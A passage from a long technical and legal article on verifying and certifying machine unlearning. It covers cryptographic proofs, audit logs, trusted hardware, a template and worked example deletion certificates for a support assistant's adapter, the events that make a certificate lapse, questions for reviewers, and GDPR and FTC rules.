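| Linear regression, removal by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Linear regression, removal by subtracting stored updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Linear regression, removal by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Neural network with four hidden neurons, training | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

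The neural network has about 50 weights, whereas a rank-16 adapter can have 131,072 for a single matrix. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try to optimise the proof system, but the gap is far too large for the support company to use this protocol on its assistant. The proving times also create a bad incentive, because gradient ascent was the fastest removal to prove and retraining was the slowest.

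Customers have to check the proof for every round, including rounds that do not concern them, or trust an auditor to check it. The protocol identifies each record by its owner as well as its content, so a company could invent a customer and add the deleted transcripts again under the new name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this case out of scope because an honest customer might have the same data. They also do not address how to prove that the company answers questions with the latest model.

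Thudi and colleagues warn that forging is possible here too, because a company could first search for a batch that imitates the deleted record and then truthfully prove that it trained on that batch. Fixing the seed and the order of the records before any request arrives would remove much of this freedom. The parties would also need rules about where new records come from, or the company could add some that imitate the deleted one.

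### Proving a simple edit instead

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) consider existing proofs of training to require too much computation for practical use, so in *ZK-APEX* they prove a much simpler computation. In their setting, a provider distributes a model to people's phones, and each phone trains its copy further on private data. The provider later wants each phone to remove from its copy the influence of certain records in the original training data. Here the phone's owner is the one who might cheat, and the provider checks the proof without seeing the owner's weights.

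The provider works out which weights matter most for the forget set and publishes a mask, a list of weights to set to zero. The phone applies the mask and adjusts its other weights to limit the damage to the model's performance on the owner's data. To check the adjustment, the proof only has to show that the adjustment solves a set of linear equations, so no training takes place inside the proof.

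For ViT-B/16, a standard image model, generating the proof took about two hours and 0.7 GB of memory on a server. The proof file was about 400 MB and took ten minutes to check. Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving a full retraining would take 25 million hours, based on timing small pieces of the computation and multiplying.

The researchers state that their proof covers the procedure and does not guarantee forgetting, which they measured separately. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost the same as the retrained model's 50.1%. The membership score fell from 0.54 to 0.50, but a score of 0.54 means the test could barely detect the data even before the removal.

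The proof also relies on information from the phone. Its owner first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the starting weights without revealing them. A dishonest owner could commit to a spare model, edit it and keep using the original. Maheri and colleagues assume that a separate proof of training rules this out. The equations use a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's performance on the owner's data is to each weight. The proof doesn't check the phone's matrix, so the provider would need further evidence that the phone calculated it correctly.

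Even when an edit is carried out honestly, the old model remains on the phone if the owner kept a copy. The system can at most control which model is used, by requiring every later answer or update to refer to the new weights.

### Trusted authorities and trusted hardware

A customer may prefer to rely on an institution. In Hendrix and colleagues' TrustErase, a trusted authority audits a released adapter and confirms which passport (a fixed random matrix) it contains. A passport only suppresses a category, so even a flawless audit is not evidence that the category was removed.

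Some processors, known as trusted hardware, can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor then signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the program and can include a hash of its result. The support company could train its new adapter in such an area and give the attestation to the customer. This should take far less computation than a cryptographic proof, since the processor only has to do the training itself, but the company needs machines with such processors. Everyone also has to trust the manufacturer and the processor's isolation, which researchers have broken in several products.

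Hardware can also help with old copies. If the company had always kept the adapter encrypted under a key that never left the processor, destroying the key would make every encrypted copy unreadable. It would not affect a copy that someone had already saved in readable form.

| Evidence | Who or what the customer must trust | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest alone | The company | That the entries are true |
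| Log and repeated replay | The auditor, and whoever holds the deposited hashes | That no other system used the records |
| Proof of training and removal | The cryptography, and an auditor if customers do not check every round | That the agreed method removes influence |
| Proof of a masked edit | The cryptography, the provider's choice of mask and the evidence for the starting model | That the model forgot the data |
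| Audit of a passport | The authority | That the weights lost what they had learned |
| Hardware attestation | The manufacturer, the processor's isolation and the program | That the company supplied the right data |

The log and replay are the most practical choice for the support company because its adapter is small enough for an auditor to retrain on the other 999 customers' transcripts and compare the hashes. The company could avoid most of the preparation by retraining from the start with fixed software and a seed chosen in advance.

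### Gaps that every method shares

Each of these methods proves something about only one computation, and no proof can show that the company has no undisclosed copies of the model. An auditor can partly check the live service by sending it unannounced questions, with random sampling switched off, and comparing its answers with the certified model's.

The proofs also don't show that the forget set is complete. If the company listed the customer's own transcripts but missed her husband's call about the same order, the replay would include that call in training, and the hashes would still match. X's search for near-duplicates reduces this risk for copied and paraphrased text, but it would probably miss a differently worded conversation that includes her phone number.

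Proofs that the adapter was retrained also don't cover earlier training stages, when the base model may have learned the number from her forum post.

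## Writing the certificate and saying when it lapses

The customer will see the certificate but probably never the training log or the test results, so the company has to state in the certificate what it removed, how it checked the removal and what it did not check. It also has to state when she should stop relying on the certificate, because the company will keep changing the assistant.

### What existing certificates record

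*What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires*, by Vishwajith Ramesh, the founder of Vy Labs, concerns a context memory, a store of entries that a model consults while it answers. Each entry has a key that works as an address, a value that holds the content, and a coefficient that sets how much the entry can contribute to an answer. Software calculates the coefficients from the positions of all the keys, and no coefficient may exceed a fixed cap. The paper's scope table covers four claims about this memory.

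| Claim | Reference | Arithmetic | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an entry whose coefficient is zero changes nothing | The current memory | 64-bit, with the leftover difference measured | Whether the memories still match after later additions |
| Removing an entry with a positive coefficient gives the right new memory | Coefficients recalculated for the remaining entries, with the same cap | 64-bit, updated step by step | A different cap, re-encoded entries, deletion from the model's weights |
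| Repeated pruning keeps the memory close to the full one | A memory that never dropped an entry | 64-bit, updated step by step | Proved equality |
| Training many memories at once | None | 32-bit approximation | The guarantees for deletion |

The arithmetic column is unusual, and the company should copy it. A proof describes exact numbers, but software rounds them. Ramesh tested the software on 80 sequences of deletions and additions, 5,120 operations in all, and only 66 sequences finished. In 207 cases the update returned a result that failed the validity checks without raising an error, so a company that relied on the proof alone could have certified some of these results. Freshly calculated references failed the same checks 221 times. Ramesh then added a program that released a result only if it passed, and otherwise tried a stricter recalculation. With it, all 5,120 operations finished,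 84 of them after a recalculation.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Missing-by-Design*, propose a certificate that software can read. Their model judges a speaker's mood from text, sound and video, and a user can ask the operator to remove one of these sources (a modality), such as sound. The method selects up to 3% of the weights, sets them to zero or adds noise to them, and issues a Modality Deletion Certificate. The certificate contains

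- the deleted modality,
- the positions of the changed weights,
- the random seed and the scale of the noise, or a commitment to them,
- the values of ε and δ,
- a hash of the released weights, and
- a short description of the tests.

Unlike the scope table, the hash ties the certificate to one file. The other entries need more care, because anyone who has the released weights, the positions, the seed and the scale can regenerate the noise and subtract it, restoring the original weights apart from rounding. The company should therefore publish a commitment to the seed, never the seed itself.

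The values of ε and δ can also be misleading. Fu and colleagues write that strict budgets require noise, but their algorithm sets the weights to zero when ε is 1 or less and adds noise only above that. A certificate with ε = 1 would then report a bound that depends on noise the algorithm never added. Even when the algorithm does add noise, it leaves at least 97% of the weights unchanged. Those weights were trained on the sound, so it is hard to see how the bound could hold against a model trained without it.

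The tests don't support one value of ε over another either. Before the deletion, an attack on the model's internal signals succeeded 78.4% of the time. Afterwards, it succeeded between 49.6% and 50.2% of the time, close to chance, at every ε from 0.5 to 4. These results are evidence that the deletion protects against this attack.

Certificates for erased disks are better established. NIST, the US standards institute, covers them in Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The current edition, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard ask for a certificate for each device. It should give the maker, model and serial number, the method and tool, how the result was checked, and the name, position and signature of whoever checked it. According to Blancco, which sells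 erasure software, the final edition keeps the certificate.

The draft separates verification, which establishes that the erasure finished properly, from validation, which establishes that the data cannot be recovered. A shredder may run without a fault and still leave pieces 50% larger than the rules allow. The support company needs the same distinction. It can verify the procedure by repeating the training run and checking that the hashes match, and it can help validate the result by trying to recover the phone number.

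The company has to add entries that a disk certificate doesn't need. A disk's serial number identifies one physical object, and shredding it is permanent, but a model is a file that people can copy, and its owner usually keeps training it.

| Entry | Scope table | Modality Deletion Certificate | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the object | None | Hash of the weights | Maker, model, serial number |
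| Reference for comparison | For three of four claims | None | None |
| Check of the result | Type of arithmetic | Description of the tests | Verification method |
| What the claim leaves out | Yes | None | Backups, optional |
| Signatory | None | None | Yes |
| End of validity | Later additions, for one claim | None | None |

### A template

The template below combines these entries with the fields that the earlier tests and proofs require.

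| Field | What to enter | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type | Module removal, influence removal, knowledge removal or suppression | The customer takes "we deleted the adapter" to mean that the assistant cannot give out her number |
| Model version and hash | Version name, a hash of every file in service, the number format and the date service began | The company tests one model and serves another |
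| Forget set | Number of records, a protected list of them, where and how the company searched for duplicates, and what it found | The company removes her transcripts and keeps a copy under another account |
| Training stage | Each stage that the claim covers | The customer assumes that the claim covers pretraining |
| Method and assumptions | Procedure, software version, settings, and evidence for each condition that a proof requires | The company quotes a bound for a model that the proof does not cover |
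| Reference model | How the company built it and from which data, or "none" | The company reports "no difference" without having compared anything |
| Tests, access and budget | Who tested, what they could see, how many attempts and how much further training they had, and the pass limits | A few polite questions pass for a thorough attack |
| Results | Every run, with the scores of the original and reference models | An average hides a failed run |
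| Exclusions | Earlier stages, backups, logs, models trained on the outputs, and anything nobody searched | The customer takes silence as coverage |
| Signatory | Name, position, employer, part in the work, and date | A company's own test looks independent, or nobody answers for a false entry |
| End of validity | A list of events and a latest date | The company shows an old certificate for a changed assistant |

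The company should take the hash from the exact files it is about to serve. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats checking what is actually released as a separate problem from proving that a method works. Its system, ExecCert, checks the rounded output a developer might release against conditions declared beforehand. The support company can do something similar without special software by writing down its pass limits before it tests the files it will serve.

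A certificate that names the customer's records in the forget set reveals her request to anyone who reads it, so the company may want to publish only hashes of the records. A plain hash of a phone number hides very little, because a computer can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers. The company should therefore combine each record with a long random value before hashing it and give that value to the customer. This lets her check that her records are on the list without letting outsiders do the same.

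The access entry should state whether the testers had the model's weights or only sent it questions. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that output tests rely on predictions from the provider under audit, who could filter them. Looking at internal signals helps only if the testers can rule out the effect of ordinary updates.

The support company should keep the tested model, the reference model and the results of each run, even after the certificate lapses. Ramesh's earlier audit of 1,200 deletions saved the measured differences but not the complete memories, so nobody can now establish whether those memories were valid. Once the tests are over, the company does not have to keep the original model, which still carries the customer's influence.

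An entry under exclusions is useful only if it is specific enough for the customer to check, such as "two nightly backups, which expire on 11 November" rather than "backups may exist". Chandramouli and Hibbard make a related point about disks in their draft. If an organisation loses track of its devices, its certificates show only that it erased particular ones, not that it erased them all.

### Three certificates for one customer

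The certificates below are for the customer who left the group of 1,000. All the details are invented. The annexes would hold the hashes, settings and full results.

In the first case, the company deletes the adapter and serves the base model alone.

> We certify module removal. On 12 October 2026 we deleted the adapter of assistant 3.2, which we had trained on the transcripts of 1,000 customers, including the 20 transcripts in annex A. We kept the base model frozen during that training and never merged the adapter into it. Since 14:00 on the day of deletion, all our servers have run the base model alone. Its hash matches the developer's release, which is our reference (annex B). We compared hashes and did not test the assistant's answers. This certificate does not cover the data that the developer used, copies of the transcripts in our other systems, which we did not search, or two nightly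 backups of the adapter, which expire on 11 November 2026. It lapses on 12 April 2027, or earlier if we load an adapter, change the base model or restore a backup. The head of engineering, who carried out the deletion, signed this certificate.

The certificate must not contain the sentence "The assistant no longer has any information about you," because the base model may have learned her phone number from her forum post, and the company did not check.

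In the second case, the company trains a new adapter for the other 999 customers.

> We certify exact influence removal for our fine-tuning only. On 19 October 2026 we replaced the adapter of assistant 3.2 with one that we trained from scratch on the other 999 customers' transcripts (hashes in annex B). We left out the 20 transcripts in annex A. We also searched all the others for the customer's name, phone number and order numbers, found one call from her husband's account, and left it out with his consent. An outside auditor repeated the training with the seed and software in annex C and obtained the same hash. The new adapter on the unchanged base model is itself the reference. This certificate does not cover the training of the base model, or a smaller assistant that we trained on the answers of version 3.1. We did not test whether anyone can extract particular facts. The certificate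 ends if we train, merge or compress the adapter, change the base model or restore an old adapter, and on 19 April 2027 at the latest. The head of engineering signs the certificate, and the auditor signs for the repeated training only.

It must not contain the sentence "The assistant cannot give out your phone number." Retraining the adapter left the base model as it was.

For the third case, suppose the company had fine-tuned the base model's weights on all 1,000 customers' data. It then has no adapter to delete, so it changes the shared weights with an approximate method.

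> We claim approximate influence removal, for our fine-tuning only, with no proved bound. On 26 October 2026 we changed the weights of assistant 4.0 to reduce the influence of the 20 transcripts in annex A. We searched for duplicates using the customer's name, phone number and order numbers, and found none. We alternated steps that raise the model's error on her transcripts with ordinary training on the others (hashes in annex B, settings in annex C). We did not retrain this model without her transcripts. Instead, we tried the method three times on 200 other records and compared each result with a retrained model. Our testers had the weights and used one membership test, based on the model's loss. The test scores were 0.48, 0.52 and 0.53, where 0.5 means no separation and our limits were 0.45 and 0.55. The loss on the removed records moved 68%, 71% and 74% of the way to the retrained model's.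 Perplexity on other text rose by 4%, 5% and 6%. This certificate does not cover the developer's pretraining, backups, attempts to extract facts, or recovery through further training. It lapses on any further change to the weights or their number format, if we restore an older model, or on 26 January 2027, whichever comes first. It is signed by the head of engineering, whose team also ran the tests.

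The certificate must not contain the sentence "Nobody can tell our model from one that never trained on your transcripts," because the company tried only one attack, on other people's records, and the loss did not move all the way to that of a model that never trained on them. These results are invented, and they are better than any that Gulati and Wunder obtained with an approximate method. A reader who saw them on a real certificate should therefore ask for the test files.

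### How a correct claim can stop holding

The company's statement that it deleted an adapter on 12 October stays true no matter how much the assistant changes. But the customer wants to know about the assistant in service today, and the evidence in her certificate may no longer apply to it.

*What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* gives a small example of how one later addition can have this effect. A context memory holds three entries, with keys at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). The software gives positive coefficients to entries that mark the edge of the group. The first two keys lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin and the third lies just inside it, so the software gives the first two entries coefficients of 0.5 and the third a coefficient of 0.

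The memory answers a query with a weighted average of the values:

answer = sum of (coefficient × similarity × value) ÷ sum of (coefficient × similarity)

Similarity here falls as the distance between the query and the key grows. The three values are 1, 2 and 9, and the answer for a query at (0.25, 0.1) is about 1.51. Removing the third entry should change nothing because its coefficient is zero, and in Ramesh's calculation the answer moved by only 0.0000000046. A certificate stating that the removal made no difference would be correct.

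A fourth entry is then added with its key at (0, −10), far below the others. The third key is now the farthest from it, so it helps mark the opposite edge. If the memory still held the third entry, the software would give it a coefficient of 0.033. Solving the paper's equations for both histories gives the following coefficients.

| Key | Full history | Third entry removed earlier |
|---|---|---|
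| (−1, 0) | 0.243 | 0.260 |
| (1, 0) | 0.243 | 0.260 |
| (0, 0.9) | 0.033 | – |
| (0, −10) | 0.481 | 0.480 |

Ramesh compares the two memories with a score that does not use the stored values, and the score differs by only 0.0041 between them. The answers can differ much more because the third entry has the largest value. If the new entry's value is 1, the same query returns about 1.98 from the full history and 1.50 from the pruned one.

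This example concerns a context memory, not trained weights, so the figure of 0.033 has no counterpart in the support company's adapter and doesn't indicate how quickly an adapter's certificate goes out of date. The example disproves the claim that the memory behaves as if nobody had removed anything, but it doesn't show the deleted entry coming back, which is what the customer would fear.

The general lesson does carry over to trained models. Comparing a system with its reference today does not show how the two will compare after later additions. Suppose the company measures the effect of the customer's transcripts on the assistant, finds almost none and decides not to retrain. Further training will start from weights that her transcripts helped to set, so the earlier measurement cannot show how large their effect will be afterward.

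A reference can also become unusable. Suppose a memory starts with 12 entries and no coefficient may exceed 1/6. The coefficients can add up to 1 only if at least six entries remain, so after a seventh deletion the company has to raise the cap, and it is then comparing the memory with the solution to a different problem. A reference also becomes unusable when the company changes its base model, because a reference adapter for the old base does not show how the new assistant would behave without the customer's data.

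### Deleting from an assistant's memory

The support company might also let its assistant remember past conversations. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) added this kind of memory to Gemma 3, a family of Google language models, without changing the trained weights. As the model reads a conversation, it stores rows of numbers for each exchange. To delete an exchange, the software excludes its rows from later answers and recalculates the coefficients of the others.

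The model computed the later rows after reading the deleted exchange, so the remaining rows may still carry some of its influence. Ramesh therefore compared the edited memory with two references. One used coefficients recalculated independently for the surviving rows. The other was a rebuild, in which the model reread the conversation without the exchange.

The edit passed the comparison with the recalculation. Over 32 test questions, the largest KL divergence was 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, well below the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. This shows that the software made the edit Ramesh had specified but does not show that the traces are gone.

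An attack could often tell edited memories from memories that had never held the record. When Ramesh scored each of 16 records separately, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, with a median of 0.67. Pooling the records gave an AUC of 0.517, which would have made the deletion look successful.

Ramesh also asked for the deleted information in 96 longer conversations.

| Condition | Conversations in which the assistant disclosed the answer |
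|---|---|
| Rows excluded | 15 |
| Rebuilt without the exchange | 13 |
| Told to forget, with nothing removed | 54 |

The difference between 15 and 13 is too small to show that the edit leaks more than the rebuild, and the test was not designed to show that the two leak equally. The rebuilt assistant can disclose an answer because other parts of the conversation support it or the model learned it in pretraining.

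The edited and rebuilt assistants agreed in some individual cases but not in others. In one conversation, a user had first reported a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later one of $400,000. After the later exchange was deleted, both assistants answered $350,000. In a version of another conversation, about a screwdriver, the edited assistant answered "Yes" and the rebuilt one "No". In a smaller pilot, editing made the deleted answers less likely than rebuilding did, which could also reveal a deletion.

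The choice of reference determines what the company can claim in a certificate. If the company excludes rows, it can write that it removed the exchange's own rows and recalculated the rest. Only a rebuild supports the claim that the memory is as it would have been without the exchange. With Ramesh's software, the edit also saved no time. A simplified version took a median of 25.1 seconds, compared with 24.9 for rebuilding the same system and 0.7 for rebuilding unmodified Gemma.

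Even a rebuilt memory is made from whatever text remains, so if the assistant repeated the customer's phone number in a later summary, the new memory will contain it unless the company deletes the summary too. The company also has to delete the data from logs and databases separately. In the version that Ramesh timed, the excluded rows stayed in storage behind a mask, and removing the mask would bring them back. A certificate for that version should describe the rows as suppressed until the company erases them.

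### Events that require a new check

The company should list the events that end a certificate in the certificate itself, so that it cannot decide afterwards which changes were important.

| Event | What may have gone wrong | New check |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The new data contains her records, or the training brings suppressed knowledge back; even a routine update shifts the loss on the forget set | Search the new data, then repeat the tests with the same budget |
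| Merging or compression | The company serves a file that nobody tested, and rounding may have undone small changes to the weights | Hash the new file and repeat the tests on it |
| A new base model | Its developer may have used her forum post, and the old reference no longer fits | Build a new reference and issue a new certificate |
| A restored backup | The old adapter returns to service, or her transcripts return to the training data | Compare hashes and remove listed records before anyone uses the backup |
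| A new deletion request | The combined bound may exceed the promised ε, or the request may depend on what the model revealed | Recalculate the bound for all removals and check whether the proof allows adaptive requests |

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes partial from perfect certification. A partially certified method starts each new removal from the unpublished result of the last one, which the company keeps in house. That model usually has less noise than the published version and has no certificate. Perfect certification is stricter and may need more computation. A company that uses a partially certified method should list the in-house model under exclusions, since an employee or a thief could examine it.

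The company has to keep some information about the customer's records to recognise them in a restored backup. The protected hashes from her certificate are enough to identify exact copies. The company can check every data set against them before training without revealing her transcripts to the engineers who run the check.

Such a list also makes renewal easy for a company that retrains its adapter at fixed intervals. The company only has to show that it applied the list and trained as stated, and one check covers everyone who has left. If the company instead made an approximate change to shared weights, it has to repeat the membership and recovery tests after every update, and over a few years these may cost more than the retraining it wanted to avoid.

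Fu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever someone updates or redeploys a model. They also warn that a company could present an old certificate again, or restore the old weights after receiving one. They suggest tying certificates to trusted hardware or to a record that nobody can rewrite. The support company could list each certificate in its signed manifest and, when one lapses, add the date and the number of its successor. A customer with an old copy could then check whether it still applies.

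If someone finds another copy of her transcripts in the original training data, the certificate was wrong when the company signed it, and the company should withdraw it and tell her rather than treat it as lapsed. If someone develops a stronger attack, the recorded results are still accurate but are weaker evidence. This can happen without any change to the assistant that would alert the company, so the certificate needs an expiry date as well as a list of events that end it.

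## Judging a certificate and the cost of claiming too much

A regulator, customer or safety reviewer may receive only the certificate. Many faults are visible from its wording alone, so a reviewer should read it critically before asking anyone to repeat a test.

### Ten questions, in order

The early questions need only the document and a hash check. The later ones need test results or outside help.

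| | Question | Answer that should stop acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which claim is this: module removal, influence removal, knowledge removal or suppression? | "We unlearned the data", or one claim with evidence for another |
| 2 | Which files does it cover, and does the company serve those files? | No hash, or a hash that does not match |
| 3 | Which records and which training stages does it cover? | No stage named, or nobody searched for copies |
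| 4 | What does it leave out? | No exclusions at all, or an exclusion for the very thing that worries the reviewer |
| 5 | What did the company compare the model with? | "Nothing", for a claim about influence or knowledge |
| 6 | Could the test have come out badly? | The original model also passes, or a model retrained without the data fails |
| 7 | Could the testers do everything that a likely attacker can do? | The testers only asked questions, but anyone can download the weights |
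| 8 | If the company claims a proved bound, what are ε, δ, the definition and the assumptions? | A missing number, or an assumption that does not hold for this model |
| 9 | Who besides the company can confirm what it did? | Nobody, or only someone who relied on logs that the company could have written afterwards |
| 10 | What has changed since the company signed? | Further training, merging, compression or a restored backup without a new check, or a date that has passed |

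Stopping means rejecting the claim as worded. The removal may still have worked, and the company can often support a narrower claim. Questions 5 to 7 rarely matter for module removal, because the hash and the service records are enough to show whether the module was removed.

The first question also covers which parts of the product the claim describes. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates model-level claims, which cover weights and adapters, from system-level claims, which also cover stores outside the model, such as search indexes and memories. Suppose the support company retrains its adapter correctly but leaves the customer's transcripts in an index that the assistant searches before it answers. The company's model-level claim would be true, but the assistant could still quote her from the index.

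The sixth question is easy to overlook. Asking it reveals tests that every model passes and tests, like the one Gulati and Wunder found, that fail a correctly retrained model.

### Three claims that go too far

Suppose the support company claims that **"the data has been deleted from the model,"** and its evidence is a server log of an engineer unloading the adapter and a hash showing that the served weights match the developer's release. The claim fails question 3 because it doesn't specify a training stage, and the base model may have learned from the customer's forum post. It also fails question 4 because the adapter file is still on a disk, and anyone with access could load it again.

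The matching hash does support a fairly strong claim. If every served weight is identical to the release, the company's fine-tuning cannot be affecting any of them, even if the company broke the conditions for safe adapter deletion during training. It can write:

> Since 14:00 on 12 October 2026 we have served the developer's original model without an adapter. Our fine-tuning on your transcripts no longer affects the weights of the model we serve. We still hold the adapter file and will destroy it by 11 November 2026. We do not know whether the developer trained on data about you, and we have not searched our other systems.

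With the log alone, the company could say only that it unloaded the adapter.

**"The model no longer knows how to grow this virus."** Suppose a developer says this because its model refused all 1,000 questions in a benchmark. The claim fails question 1, because refusals are evidence of suppression, not of knowledge removal. The developer's strongest claim is:

> We asked version 4.0 each of the 1,000 listed questions once, in English, and it refused every time. We claim suppression against direct questions of this kind. We did not try rewording, repeated attempts, supplied passages or further training.

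Even 1,000 refusals in 1,000 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that answers 0.3% of such questions. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. To support the original claim, the developer would need recovery tests and a comparison with a model that was never taught the material.

**"We have certified the unlearning of your data"** could mean that someone proved a bound, or only that a manager signed a form. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* reserves "certificate" for claims with a proof that covers the stated model and data. The sentence fails questions 3 and 8 because it doesn't state ε or a training stage.

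To judge a certificate, a reader would need to know how it defines unlearning as well as its ε. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), for example, defines certified unlearning with only one of the two inequalities that Guo and colleagues use. At ε = 3, that inequality alone would not limit the detection rate of an inspector who wrongly flags 5% of retrained models.

A reviewer should also ask whether the bound covers the optimiser state, which can carry the deleted records' influence into later training. *Form and Function* (2026) derives the noise needed to cover it for one optimiser:

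σ ≥ α√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Here α limits how far the state after deletion can be from the correct one, and σ is the scale of the noise. With α = 0.01, δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, σ must be at least 0.048.

Some values of ε depend on an estimate. Dolgova and Stich note that if the estimate proves too optimistic, the company can recalculate ε for the same run without unlearning again, so a reviewer should ask for the latest figure. Rounding can also invalidate a bound. ExecCert, the system in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, checks for this by either recalculating the method's own bound for the actual output or comparing that output with the result of retraining on the current retain set.

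Suppose the company did run a method with a valid proof, on the small classifier that sorts its incoming questions. It can write:

> We removed the influence of the 20 transcripts in annex A from question sorter 2.1 by noisy fine-tuning. For our own training of the sorter, the two-sided definition in annex B holds with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The bound covers the released weights, but not the saved optimiser state or the public language model that supplies the sorter's input.

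If it has no valid proof, it should drop the word "certified" and write that it changed the weights to reduce the transcripts' influence, with no proved bound.

### What European law asks of a model

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay, if one of several grounds applies. For example, the customer may have withdrawn her consent, or the company may have used her transcripts unlawfully. There are exceptions, such as for data needed for legal claims. The article does not mention trained models, so it leaves open whether the company must also remove the transcripts' influence from its adapter.

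The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed part of this in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It holds that a model's weights may have absorbed personal data, even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce any. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if

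- the likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set from the model is insignificant, and
- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Both conditions have to hold for every person in the training data, against all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can access.

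A deletion certificate does not establish that a model is anonymous. When the company retrains its adapter without one customer's transcripts, the new adapter is still trained on 999 other people's transcripts, so the model may still contain personal data. The company needs separate evidence before it calls the model anonymous. A model could in principle meet the anonymity test without any unlearning, if nobody could reasonably get a person's data out of it.

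The Opinion supports several of the ten questions. The EDPB writes that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It asks authorities to look for reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. A bare assertion of anonymity does not exempt a model from the GDPR. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

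The EDPB says little about unlearning in the Opinion. Among optional safeguards, it suggests letting people report that a model has memorised their data, so the company can assess "relevant unlearning techniques". Elsewhere it mentions techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Removal and suppression are different claims, and neither passage sets a standard for success. The EDPB also distinguishes these safeguards from what the law already requires, so a company cannot cite them as proof that approximate unlearning satisfies Article 17.

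An authority that finds a model was trained unlawfully can fine the company, order it to erase part of the data set or, if that is not possible, order it to erase the whole data set or the model. The authority should consider whether the order is proportionate, including whether it is technically and financially feasible, and may take into account remedies such as retraining. If the unlawful data affected only one adapter, a company that can retrain that adapter therefore has an argument against having to erase the whole model.

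### Drafts and amendments in 2026

The EDPB published two relevant drafts for consultation in July 2026. The EDPB (2026) writes in its draft guidelines on web scraping that, with current technology, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. It counts this difficulty among the consequences for the people concerned, and the more serious those consequences are, the harder it is for a developer to justify scraping without consent. The law firm Revera reports in *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* that the draft also mentions model unlearning in connection with safeguards for sensitive data.

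Lawyers writing for Privacy World (2026) object that the EDPB borrows its approach to sensitive data from a court case about search engines. They argue that a trained model lacks what made that approach workable, because a developer cannot remove one person's data and can only filter outputs. This is nearly true of pretraining at current costs, but too broad for the support company, which can remove one customer's influence from its fine-tuning by training a new adapter.

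The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), treats anonymity as depending on who holds the data. Suppose the company replaces customers' names with codes and sends the transcripts to an independent research institute. The transcripts may be anonymous for the institute, if it cannot realistically identify anyone, but they are still personal data for the company, which holds the key. The EDPB explicitly gives no guidance on legal duties to erase the original data, so the draft does not settle what Article 17 requires of a model. It recommends periodic reassessment as good practice, which is consistent with giving a certificate an expiry date.

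The European Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 9(5), which the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026) reproduces, would cover special categories of data, such as health or political opinions, in AI development. A company would have to try to avoid collecting such data. If it still found some in its training data or model, the company would have to remove that data. If removal required disproportionate effort, it would instead have to protect the data from being used in outputs or disclosed to others.

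Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) read the exception as covering data that remains despite a company's careful efforts to avoid it. The Commission, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that removing memorised data may take disproportionate effort when it would mean re-engineering the model.

In the terms used here, the proposal accepts suppression when removal is too difficult. It would not cover the customer's phone number, which is not special-category data, but it could apply if she had told the support team that she needed a working connection for her heart monitor. The company could hardly argue that retraining a small adapter without that transcript would be disproportionate, but the base model's developer would have a better case. The proposed text does not say how a company should show that it has removed data from a model. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of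 AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, recommends that the duty to avoid, remove or protect last for the system's whole life, which would rule out a single certificate with no end date.

None of this was law in early November 2026. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the position would keep the definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when coded data counts as personal. But The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays criticism from the campaign group noyb, describes a narrower definition. Both accounts may describe the same change, since a new article can narrow what the law covers without altering the definition. The Council still has to negotiate the text with Parliament and the Commission.

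### Deleting models under US consumer law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 17. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5(a) of the FTC Act. It has used this power against a company that allegedly broke a promise to delete data.

Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever. In a 2021 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but had turned it on automatically for most of them. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the deletion promise was a separate count in the complaint, and Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

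The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and also the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the order's definition, which covers models "developed in whole or in part" using the biometric information Everalbum collected from users.

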